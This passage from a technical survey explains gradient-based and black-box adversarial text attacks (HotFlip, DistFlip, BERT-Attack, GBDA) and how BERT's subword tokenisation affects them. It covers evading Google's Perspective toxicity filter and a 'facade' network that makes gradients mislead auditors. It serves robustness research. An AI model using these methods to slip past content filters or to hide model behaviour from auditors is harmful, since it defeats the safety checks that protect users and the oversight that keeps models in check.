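Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset of short news texts in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. In their classifier, a convolutional network computes a vector for each word from its characters, and a two-layer LSTM reads the word vectors. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to alter the meaning.

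HotFlip could sometimes change a classifier's prediction by changing one letter. When it replaced "mood" with "mooP" in a sentence about the centenary of Soweto, the prediction changed from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. In another text, replacing "opposition" with "oBposition" changed the prediction from World, with 75% confidence, to Business, with 94%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a tenth of the test set, counting it as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence at or above a set threshold. Even with the threshold at 0.9, the beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about 12 or 13 in a 300-character text, so the single-letter examples are unusually easy cases. About 80% of the changes were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

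The HotFlip paper compares its method with a black-box attack that changes random characters to any other character and uses the classifier's responses to guide a greedy search. The black-box attack had a lower success rate. Part of that gap may come from the search, since HotFlip also did worse with greedy search than with beam search, especially at high confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to how it represents misspelled words. A word-level model would treat "loral" as the unknown token. The character-level model computes a vector for any string of letters, and its vector for "loral" was closest to those for "moral" and "coral", while "local" was not among the nearest five. Similarly, "taln" was close to "tall" and "tale" instead of "talk". The network therefore treats a misspelling as a different word, while a person uses the rest of the sentence to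 work out the intended one.

#### Training on the altered texts

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. To save more time, they used only flips and made them all at once from a single backward pass, changing 20% of the characters in each training text. They then attacked each trained model with the slower beam search, also limited to flips:

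| Training method | Error on unaltered texts | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The embedding noise method adapts the approach of Miyato and colleagues from words to characters. Although it never produces a text that anyone could type, it protected the classifier better than training on random misspellings. HotFlip training worked best on both measures, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider this rate unacceptably high and attribute it mainly to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the beam search used in the test. All the attacks in the table are HotFlip attacks, which gives HotFlip training an advantage over the other methods.

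#### What readers made of them

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether their changes had altered the texts' true labels by asking crowd workers to label 600 news texts. The classifier had originally labelled all 600 correctly, but the researchers had altered half of them so that it got them wrong. At least three workers labelled each text. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

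This is good evidence that the character changes rarely altered the topic, which is all the label describes. News topics are a fairly forgiving test because a reader can often identify a sports report from a few intact words, even if others are illegible. The workers also did not judge whether the texts looked normal, and changes such as the capital letter at the end of "mooP" are easy to spot.

### Word swaps under constraints

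HotFlip needs no new mathematics to attack a word-level model, since the one-hot vectors simply cover words instead of characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. To keep the meaning, they allowed a swap only under three conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
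- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The original word is not a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and the new word is not another form of the original.

In the invented example, the cosine similarity between "good" and "bad" is about −1, so the first condition rules out "bad". "Fine" has a similarity of 0.89 and remains available. Miyato and colleagues found that trained embeddings don't always separate "good" and "bad" so clearly, and the part-of-speech rule would not exclude "bad" because both words are adjectives.

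Under these conditions, the attack found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one, a scathing review called "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The praise is for the title and the review remains hostile, but the network seems to have given the stronger positive word more weight than the criticism around it.

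Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models. But the 2% figure depends heavily on which swaps their filter allowed and which network they attacked. A looser filter would let more swaps through, including more that change the true label. The researchers did not ask human readers to judge the 41 sentences.

### How much the gradient contributes

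How much the gradient helps depends on the attacker's goal. In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked character-level systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. When the aim was only to make the translation worse, random edits to every word often did nearly as much damage as edits chosen by gradient. For French, random insertions reduced the BLEU score to 4.85 and gradient-chosen insertions reduced it to 4.74. The gap was larger for flips, where the attacker has to choose among many replacement letters: random flips reduced the score to 6.98 and gradient-chosen flips to 4.27.

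The gradient was much more useful when the attack had a specific aim. To remove one chosen word from the translation of a French sentence, the gradient attack changed 1.9 characters on average and used about 2,300 queries, compared with 7.7 characters and 8,900 queries for the random attack. The running times were still similar because the gradient attack also had to run backward passes and sort the scores. The hardest task was to replace the chosen word with a particular alternative. In one success, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath".

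Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made a similar comparison on newer models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. These models predict the next token instead of classifying text, so the test measured their loss, which is higher when they predict worse. The attack chose positions at random, used the swap score to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and then ran the model with each one to find the token that raised the loss most. The control put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 30% of tokens changed, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 11.03 under the attack and to 8.52 under the control. The attack had the larger effect on all six models.

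The trial runs probably account for much of this difference. With a shortlist of one token, which relies on the swap score alone, the loss was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. That fits the finding in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) that the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time. Chan and colleagues did not include a control that picked the best of 50 random tokens, which would have shown how much the gradient adds to the trial runs.

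#### A second model that imitates HotFlip

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) asked whether another network could learn to make HotFlip's choices without computing gradients during the attack. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia discussions to detect toxic comments, then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each a probability below 0.15 of being toxic. Every flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the position and new character as the correct output. A second network, DistFlip, learned to predict the next flip from tens of thousands of these examples.

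They trained several versions of DistFlip on the output of different searches. The best, DistFlip+, learned from HotFlip+, a slower search that uses gradients to discard weak candidates and then runs the classifier on the rest. The table gives the average number of flips needed to change the original classifier's answer and the time per comment, with DistFlip+ as the unit:

| Attack | Gradients during the attack | Flips per comment | Relative time |
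|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | Yes | 3.2 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | Yes | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | Yes | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| DistFlip+ | No | 5.05 | 1 |
| Random flips | No | 56.0 | not given |

DistFlip+ needed slightly more flips than the ordinary HotFlip searches but was 19 to 39 times faster. Much of the information in the gradients must therefore follow patterns that hold across many comments, such as which letters to change in a common insult. The second network still depends on gradients indirectly, because HotFlip produced its training examples.

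Gil and colleagues also used DistFlip+ to attack Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic and does not reveal its parameters. They relied on adversarial examples transferring from their own classifier. On 136 toxic comments, an average of five flips lowered the API's estimate from 0.90 to 0.67. The label changed from toxic to either "uncertain" or "non-toxic" for 42% of the comments. Since "uncertain" covers estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, this is a weaker result than 42% of toxic comments being labelled non-toxic.

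Human annotators labelled 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. They evidently still recognised the insults despite the misspellings. The altered sentences came from DistFlip-5, an earlier version trained on a simpler search, so the result does not directly apply to the comments sent to Google's service.

#### A model whose gradients mislead

HotFlip works only if the gradient says something useful about the model's behaviour. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that a developer can break this connection on purpose, for example to hide from an auditor which words a classifier relies on. They trained a small extra network, the facade, to do two things at once: give every class the same score, and have very large gradients at words that don't matter. They then added its output to that of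 the original model:

merged model = original model + facade

Adding equal scores to every class does not affect which class wins, so the predictions stay almost the same. But the gradients also add, and the facade's are much larger, so they dominate the total. A function can have small values and steep slopes if it rises and falls quickly. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000t) never exceeds 0.01, yet its slope reaches 10. A first-order estimate extends that slope in a straight line to the replacement token and predicts a large change that never happens.

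For a BERT sentiment classifier, the merged model gave the same answer as the original on 99% of texts. Wang and colleagues attacked both with a version of HotFlip that starts with the token whose gradient is largest. When the facade had large gradients at the first word of the text, the attack usually wasted its first flip there. One flip was enough to fool the original classifier in 31.7% of cases, while the merged model took two flips in 31.4%.

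A facade with large gradients at stop words harmed HotFlip more, because the attack tried all the stop words before the words that mattered. Wang and colleagues call HotFlip "nearly useless" for analysing this model. When they also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the attack took 6.6 flips on average.

The merged model is no more robust than the original, since it gives nearly the same answers to the same texts. A developer who reported only how many flips HotFlip needed could make the model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues expect that this manipulation won't affect methods that only query the model, and recommend that auditors use several kinds of analysis.

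## Why subword tokenisation blocks word substitution in BERT

HotFlip can score a word swap only if each of the two words has its own embedding and occupies exactly one input position. In a word-level model, every word in the vocabulary meets this condition. BERT's vocabulary has only 30,522 entries, many of them pieces of words, so a large share of English words fail the condition because they are split into several tokens.

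### How BERT splits a word

BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, learns its vocabulary in much the same way as byte pair encoding but splits new text differently, according to the lesson *WordPiece tokenization*. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, cuts it off and repeats this on the remainder, whereas byte pair encoding replays a list of merges. A piece that continues a word has the prefix "##", so "##on" and the word "on" are separate entries with separate embeddings.

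*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which BERT keeps as a single token. Changing one letter to make "bosfon" replaces that token with three others, "bo", "##sf" and "##on".

### Words without an embedding

Suppose the attacker wants to estimate how much the loss would rise if "bosfon" replaced "boston". The swap score is (e_new − e_old) · g, where g is the gradient at that position and e_old is the embedding of "boston". e_new would be the embedding of "bosfon", but BERT's embedding matrix has no row for that word, so the score can't be computed. The same is true of any correctly spelled word that BERT splits into subwords.

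An attacker could construct an embedding for a word missing from the vocabulary. FMAT's *Check if mask words are in the model vocabulary*, a help page for a package that tests language models with fill-in-the-blank sentences, describes an option that temporarily adds a missing word, using the sum or mean of its pieces' embeddings. The attacker could then estimate the effect of substituting that word, but the estimate would be for a single vector that the target model never receives. The word "bosfon", for example, enters the network as three separate vectors.

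### Replacements of a different length

The change from one token to three also moves the rest of the sentence. Leaving out the markers that BERT adds at the start and end, "the game in boston was long" has six tokens, and the misspelled version has eight:

| Position | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | game | game |
| 3 | in | in |
| 4 | boston | bo |
| 5 | was | ##sf |
| 6 | long | ##on |
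| 7 | (none) | was |
| 8 | (none) | long |

The gradient for the original sentence has six rows, one per position. It can be used to estimate the effect of replacing "boston" with "bo" at position 4, but it has no rows for positions 7 and 8. BERT also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the input vectors for "was" and "long" change when those words shift position, even though the words themselves stay the same.

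HotFlip had a similar problem with inserted letters and treated the resulting shift as a series of flips. That shift stopped at the end of the word, because each word had its own padded row. In BERT it would run to the end of the text, and the estimate would have to add up the effects of a large swap at every later token. The attacker could instead run the model on the altered sentence to get the exact loss, but that takes one forward pass per candidate, which the gradient was meant to avoid.

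### Several gradients for one word

Many attacks start by finding the most important word, often by comparing the lengths of the gradients at different words. A word that BERT has split has one gradient for each subword, so the attacker has to combine them. Liu and colleagues measure the word's importance as the average length of its subword gradients.

The rule for combining the gradients of a word's pieces can change which word ranks first. In an invented example, the gradient lengths are 0.9 at "bo", 0.2 at "##sf", 0.1 at "##on" and 0.5 at the single-token word "long". The average for "bosfon" is 0.4, so it ranks below "long", but it would rank above "long" if the attacker used the largest value, 0.9. Averaging therefore tends to lower the rank of a split word when only one of its pieces matters. Averaging lengths also discards the direction of each gradient, so it can suggest which word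 to replace but not what to replace it with.

### Letters without a gradient

HotFlip's original attack scored every letter that could replace the "t" in "boston". It can't do this against BERT, because the tokeniser looks up one embedding row for the whole word and the model works only with that row. No part of the row corresponds to the "t", so the loss has no gradient with respect to that letter. Liu and colleagues conclude that a white-box attack can't work on single characters in a transformer, and they swap subwords to produce misspellings instead.

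BERT's vocabulary includes all 26 letters of the English alphabet as continuation pieces, from "##a" to "##z", each with an embedding. If an attacker spelled out "boston" as "b", "##o", "##s", "##t", "##o", "##n", every letter would have a gradient. But BERT would never receive the word in that form, because its tokeniser always takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits.

### Retokenisation

An attacker who chooses subwords has to convert them to text before submitting them. Tokeniser software includes a decoder that turns token numbers back into text, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* describes. The tokeniser then splits the submitted text again, which is called retokenisation, and this may produce different tokens from the ones the attacker chose.

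An attacker might split "boston" into "bo", "##st" and "##on" to get a middle piece to modify. But BERT reads the written word "boston" as one token, so the gradients computed for the three pieces apply to an input that the text never produces.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the pieces "bo", "sl" and "on" spell the altered word "boslon", which the tokeniser splits into "bos" and "lon". The example probably comes from one of the other three models they attacked, since a tokeniser that picks the longest match and has "bos" as the start of a word would also have split "bosfon" after the "s". Retokenisation may not undo an attack, because the new tokens may also mislead the model, and Liu and colleagues trace only a few failures to retokenisation.

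An attacker with full control of the model could skip the text and feed in the chosen tokens directly. The attack would no longer show that the model can be fooled by text someone could type.

### BERT-Attack and the number of subword combinations

If an attacker can't use gradients to score whole replacements for a split word, they can build replacements from pieces and try them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) does this with a black-box attack, which uses the target's scores but not its gradients. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by their effect on those scores, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. Because it masks the whole word, it doesn't have to combine the importance of separate pieces.

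A second BERT model, trained to fill in hidden words, then proposes replacements. Li and colleagues give it the original text with nothing hidden, which keeps the proposals closer to the original meaning. They explain that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent a guess.

For a word with its own vocabulary entry, the attack takes the K most likely tokens at that position. For a word split into t subwords, it takes the K most likely tokens at each of the t positions and forms every combination, which gives K^t candidates. K was 48 in the original experiments, according to a comment in the code of TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks. The comment cites correspondence with the author.

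With K = 48, a word of two subwords has 2,304 combinations, a word of three has 110,592, and a word of four has more than 5.3 million. OpenAttack, another library, defaults to K = 36, which reduces the number for three subwords to 46,656.

#### Ranking the combinations

BERT-Attack keeps only the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. In the code of TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, the perplexity of a combination c₁, …, c_t is

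PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(cᵢ))

Here pᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability that the second BERT assigns to piece cᵢ at the i-th position of the word. If three pieces have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. If the last piece had a probability of 0.1 instead, the perplexity would be about 4.6, and the combination would rank higher.

These probabilities all come from a single pass over the original text, so each piece's score doesn't depend on the new pieces next to it. Three pieces can each suit their position and still not form a word when joined. The highest-scoring combination always consists of the most likely piece at each position, and a program could work down from there to find the next best combinations without listing all 110,592.

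TextAttack's code lists all the combinations and calls a function to sort them, but it doesn't store the sorted list. It therefore keeps the first 48 combinations in the order it generated them. That order varies the last subword fastest, so for a word of three subwords, nearly all the remaining candidates share the same first two. Anyone who evaluates BERT-Attack with this code tests a narrower search than the one Li and colleagues describe.

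The attack then puts each surviving candidate into the text and submits the result to the target. It stops if the label changes. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. Retokenisation can't skew this search, because every trial runs on the written text.

The large number of combinations seems to add little running time in practice. On IMDb film reviews, Li and colleagues report 16.0 seconds per text with subword combinations and 14.2 seconds without them. TextAttack's version carries a warning that the attack is "super slow" and a recommendation to use a smaller K, so the running time evidently depends on the implementation. It also depends on how many words in a text BERT splits, and into how many pieces.

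### What TextAttack's HotFlip requires of a model

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) also includes a version of HotFlip's word-level attack, one of 16 attacks that the library reproduces. This version keeps the original experiment's limits on which words can replace each other, changes at most two words and uses beam search with a width of 10.

According to its documentation, the TextAttack function that makes the swaps requires a model with a word-embedding matrix and a function that converts token IDs into words. The program uses the matrix to compute a swap score for every vocabulary entry, and the conversion function to turn the best entry into a word it can insert in the text.

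The code also works correctly only if every word before the one being replaced is a single token, a condition this description leaves out. To score replacements for the fourth word of a text, the code takes the fourth row of the gradient. For "the game in bosfon was long", BERT's input is a marker followed by "the", "game", "in", "bo", "##sf", "##on", "was" and "long". The fourth row therefore belongs to "in" rather than "bosfon", and the sixth to "##sf" rather than "long". Always counting one row further would correct for the marker, but no fixed correction works for split words, since their number varies from text to text.

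TextAttack prevents such errors with a check that runs before the attack. The check accepts only the library's own LSTM classifier and raises an error for every other model, including BERT and its relatives. The reason, according to a comment in the code, is that a gradient for an individual word is available only if the model uses a word-based tokeniser.

The check is stricter than that reason requires. It also excludes TextAttack's own word-level convolutional network, although Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their word-level experiment on a network of that kind. For models from the Hugging Face library, including BERT, TextAttack has code that returns a gradient for every token, but it lacks code that works out which tokens belong to which word. The current check would also stop a sample command that Morris and colleagues give for training DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on HotFlip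 examples.

The limits in the recipe affect HotFlip's results, as does the tokeniser. Morris and colleagues ran the recipe on an LSTM that classified short film-review sentences, where every word is one token and HotFlip works as intended. HotFlip lowered accuracy from 77.30% to 64.57%, while the black-box attack TextFooler lowered it to 2.23%. A weak HotFlip result on BERT under the same limits would therefore not be enough to show that subwords were the cause.

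### How much word substitution remains

Subword tokenisation does not block swaps between two words that each have their own vocabulary entry. Replacing "boston" with another single-token word leaves the sentence with the same number of tokens, and both words have embeddings, so the swap score applies unchanged. Wang and colleagues used HotFlip this way on a BERT sentiment classifier, swapping individual vocabulary entries.

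Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, point out a different difficulty. The vectors inside BERT depend on the surrounding words, so there is no fixed list of them to search. Their toolkit for explaining a model's predictions instead searches the vectors from the last layer before context comes in, which in BERT is the table of token embeddings. The gradient still reflects the context because it passes back through all the later layers. This solves the problem of context, but the table still has rows only for vocabulary entries.

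Some swaps between split words also remain possible. If the old and the new word both split into three pieces, the attacker can add three swap scores, one for each position:

score = Σᵢ (e_new,i − e_old,i) · gᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

An attacker could compute this for every three-piece word in a dictionary. Errors in the three estimates may add up, as they do in any attack that makes several changes at once. The attacker can't use the gradient to compare a three-piece word with replacements of one, two or four pieces, and so can no longer choose freely among all words.

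Swaps of single subwords work too. The attacker can replace "##sf" with "##st" and read the score directly from the gradient, provided the new text splits into the tokens the attacker expects. Liu and colleagues count how many continuing pieces of each length a vocabulary contains. They don't name the model, but the notation is BERT's:

| Letters in the piece | Pieces in the vocabulary | Possible letter strings | Share available |
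|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 2 | 438 | 676 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 17,576 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,573 | 456,976 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 695 | 11,881,376 | 0.006% |

An attacker can thus make most one- or two-letter changes by swapping a piece, but few longer ones. Choosing pieces freely is also a poor way to find real words. The table lists 4,170 pieces, so the last two places of a three-piece word alone allow about 17 million combinations, most of which don't form real words.

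#### An estimate from the vocabulary

Subtracting the 4,170 continuing pieces from BERT's 30,522 entries leaves 26,352, which is an upper limit on the number of whole words. Some of these entries are longer pieces, punctuation marks, reserved entries or beginnings such as "bo", so the number of usable words is probably a little over 20,000. Even the upper limit is only about 5% of a word-level vocabulary with 500,000 entries.

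The loss looks much smaller in running text, because the words with their own entries are the common ones. Subword tokenisation made Sennrich and colleagues' German corpus only 12% longer. Each split adds at least one token, so at most 12% of the words were split. This figure is only a rough guide for BERT, which has about half as many vocabulary entries but is used on English, which has fewer long compounds than German. Li and colleagues also say that most words remain single tokens in BERT.

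If a sentence has 20 single-token words and each has 20,000 possible replacements, the attacker still has 400,000 swaps to choose from and can score them all with one backward pass. The attacker is more likely to miss a suitable synonym than to run out of words to try, because a rarer synonym may not have its own entry in BERT's vocabulary.

#### Attacks without split words

Li and colleagues tested how much their attack depended on split words by running it again without them. The attack then replaced only single-token words, each with another single token, and these are exactly the swaps that a gradient can score. They used Yelp reviews and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither:

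| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After full attack | After attack without split words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% |

Without split words, the attack still changed the model's answer on about 93% of the Yelp reviews that the model had classified correctly, compared with 95% for the full attack. On MNLI, the figures were 83% and 86%. The restricted attack had to change slightly more words, 4.3% instead of 4.1% on Yelp and 9.3% instead of 7.9% on MNLI.

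Another black-box attack, BAE, similarly discards all subwords that BERT proposes, according to correspondence with its author in TextAttack's code. In tests by Liu and colleagues, BAE still reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 13.0%.

These results suggest that single-token words offer enough replacements to fool BERT on most texts of this kind. They don't show that a gradient would find the right ones, because both attacks tested their candidates on the target model. Reviews and news also use mostly common words. In medical or legal texts, more of the important words are rare, so BERT would split more of the words an attacker most wants to replace.

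## GBDA, which optimises token probabilities instead of tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position in the text and uses gradients to adjust all of these probabilities together. A language model scores how well neighbouring tokens fit, so the attack can treat whole words and pieces of words alike. The attacker then samples tokens from the final probabilities. GBDA doesn't list subword combinations for a split word, whereas BERT-Attack lists them and has to discard nearly all of them.

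### From a matrix of scores to a mixture of embeddings

For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, GBDA stores a matrix of scores, Θ, with n rows and V columns. Row i holds a score for each token that could stand at position i, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities πᵢ. The attacker then feeds the model an average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

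e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ eⱼ

If one token has a probability of 1, the input at that position is that token's embedding. Otherwise, it is a mixture of embeddings that no typed text would produce but the network can still process. The scores that determine the probabilities can take any value, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

The search starts near the original text. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts with 0. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and a score of 15 gives it about 99%.

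Suppose the scores at one position have reached 2 for "good", 1 for "fine" and 0 for "bad", whose invented embeddings from earlier are (1.0, 0.0), (0.6, 0.3) and (−1.0, 0.1). Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the mixture is (0.72, 0.08), which lies between "good" and "fine".

### Gumbel noise and temperature

Optimising the mixture directly might not help the attacker. An equal mixture of "good" and "bad" is (0, 0.05), which is far from both words, so it might fool the model even if neither word does. GBDA therefore optimises random samples that can be made to resemble single tokens. The sampling method comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), which introduced it for training networks that choose at random between categories.

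For each token j, the method draws a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value γⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ). It adds the noise to the score θⱼ, divides by a temperature T and applies softmax:

π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + γⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + γᵥ)/T)

If the three random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise values are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The noisy scores are then 1.81 for "good", 2.50 for "fine" and 0.37 for "bad", so "fine" comes out on top in this draw. The temperature determines by how much:

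| Temperature | good | fine | bad | Mixture of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 | (0.60, 0.30) |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 | (0.61, 0.19) |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 | (0.26, 0.14) |

At a temperature of 0.1 the mixture is practically the embedding of "fine", while at 10 it is a blend of all three words. Over many draws, the share in which each token has the highest noisy score matches its softmax probability, here 67%, 24% and 9%. Jang and colleagues explain that at low temperatures the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. In their experiments they usually began with a high temperature and lowered it gradually.

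Once the noise has been drawn it is a constant, and everything between the scores and the loss is ordinary arithmetic. Backpropagation can therefore compute the rate at which the attacker's loss ℓ changes with each score. With g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding at this position,

∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = (1/T) · π̃ⱼ · (eⱼ − e(π̃)) · g

This is HotFlip's swap score with the mixture in place of the old token, multiplied by the new token's current share of the mixture. GBDA lowers its own loss, while HotFlip raises the classifier's loss, so the gradient in the example changes sign and becomes (0.6, −0.8). At a temperature of 1, the rates are 0.121 for "good", −0.056 for "fine" and −0.065 for "bad". A gradient descent step therefore lowers the score of "good" and raises the other two. It raises "bad" slightly more than "fine". Because "bad" would reverse the meaning, the attack needs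 something else to keep its probability down.

### The three parts of the loss

GBDA minimises the average, over random draws, of a sum with three parts:

margin loss + λ_lm · fluency loss + λ_sim · similarity loss

The margin loss compares the class scores before the softmax. With φ_y for the score of the correct class and φ_k for the score of another class,

margin loss = max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0)

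In the toy classifier, "I hate this movie" scored 0.7 for negative and −0.7 for positive. With κ at 5, the margin loss is 0.7 + 0.7 + 5 = 6.4, and it falls to 0 only when the positive score leads by at least 5. While that lead holds, the margin loss has no effect and the search can improve the wording. Guo and colleagues set κ to 3, 5 or 10. A wide margin also leaves room for the lead to shrink when real tokens replace the mixtures.

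The fluency loss comes from a causal language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. For ordinary text, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to the actual tokens. For mixtures, the attack weights each logarithm by the token's share:

fluency loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ π̃ᵢⱼ ln p(j | mixtures before position i)

If the language model gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.2 and "bad" 0.1, the mixture at temperature 1 adds 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.62 × 1.61 + 0.07 × 2.30, or about 1.38, to the loss. A subword that doesn't continue the previous piece gets a very low probability and so a large penalty.

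The sum makes sense only if column j of the matrix stands for the same token in both models, so the language model must share the target's tokeniser. GPT-2 is a causal language model, so the original pretrained version can be used when GPT-2 is the target. BERT is not a causal language model, so Guo and colleagues had to train one with BERT's vocabulary.

The similarity loss is 1 − R, where R is a BERTScore, a measure of how closely one text matches another in meaning. A language model computes a vector for each token in context, uᵢ for the original text and vⱼ for the altered one, and

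R = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

R scores each original token by its best match anywhere in the altered text. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for rarer tokens. If a text had two tokens with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and best matches of 1.0 and 0.7, R would be 0.76 and the loss 0.24. This loss is small, but it is multiplied by λ_sim, which ranges from 20 to 200, while λ_lm is 1.

All three parts are differentiable, so the attacker can adjust the whole matrix by gradient descent. Guo and colleagues run 100 steps with ten random draws in each. Every step needs forward and backward passes through the target model and the models that measure fluency and similarity. The attack takes about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

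After the last step, the attacker draws a token for each position from the final probabilities and submits the resulting text to the target, repeating this until the target gives a wrong label, up to 100 times. The draws are independent, so if the matrix gave "New" and "San" equal probability at one position, and "York" and "Diego" equal probability at the next, a quarter of the texts would contain "New Diego". Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker could filter out unnatural samples, but they check only whether the model is wrong. The attack also has no fixed limit on how many tokens it changes.

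### White-box results

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset on three transformers: GPT-2, BERT and an English–German version of XLM, a multilingual model. DBPedia is a set of articles to be sorted by topic. In MNLI, the attack changed either the second sentence of a pair (the hypothesis) or the first (the premise):

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
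| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 3.5% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.4% |
| IMDb | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 1.8% |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 81.7% → 2.8% | 76.9% → 5.4% | 84.6% → 5.5% |
| MNLI, premise | 81.7% → 11.0% | 76.9% → 13.1% | 84.6% → 11.3% |

A preprint by Guo and colleagues reports slightly different results for BERT, with accuracy falling from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDb. In both sets of results, the attack left BERT correct on only a few percent of texts, despite its subword tokenisation.

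These figures depend heavily on λ_sim, the weight of the similarity term. When Hou, Jia and colleagues later ran GBDA against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on only 70% of texts, compared with the roughly 96% implied by a fall from 95.1% to 3.5%. They had set λ_sim to 200, the top of the recommended range, because lower values produced very poor texts.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the changes. Crowd workers saw an original Yelp review beside an altered one and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, the black-box attack that discards subwords, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The workers did not have to judge what the reviews meant, and the changes may have altered the true label of some published examples.

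### Transfer from GPT-2 to BERT

An attacker who has run GBDA on one model can keep drawing texts from the matrix and submit them to another. Guo and colleagues optimised the matrix on GPT-2 and then submitted up to 1,000 samples per text to BERT. This needs the gradients of GPT-2 but only the labels of BERT, whereas the black-box attacks they compared it with need BERT's scores. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets:

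| Dataset | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 13.0% (419) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 12.0% (434) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDb | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 24.0% (592) | 13.6% (1,134) |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 2.3% (37) | 7.9% (19) | 25.4% (68) | 9.6% (78) |
| MNLI, premise | 10.8% (133) | 11.9% (44) | 36.2% (120) | 25.3% (152) |

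GBDA left BERT with the lowest accuracy on every dataset, although BERT-Attack needed fewer queries on MNLI. The query counts exclude the computation on GPT-2, which takes the attacker time but doesn't alert the target's operator. On an automatic measure of similarity, GBDA's texts were closer to the originals than BERT-Attack's but further than BAE's.

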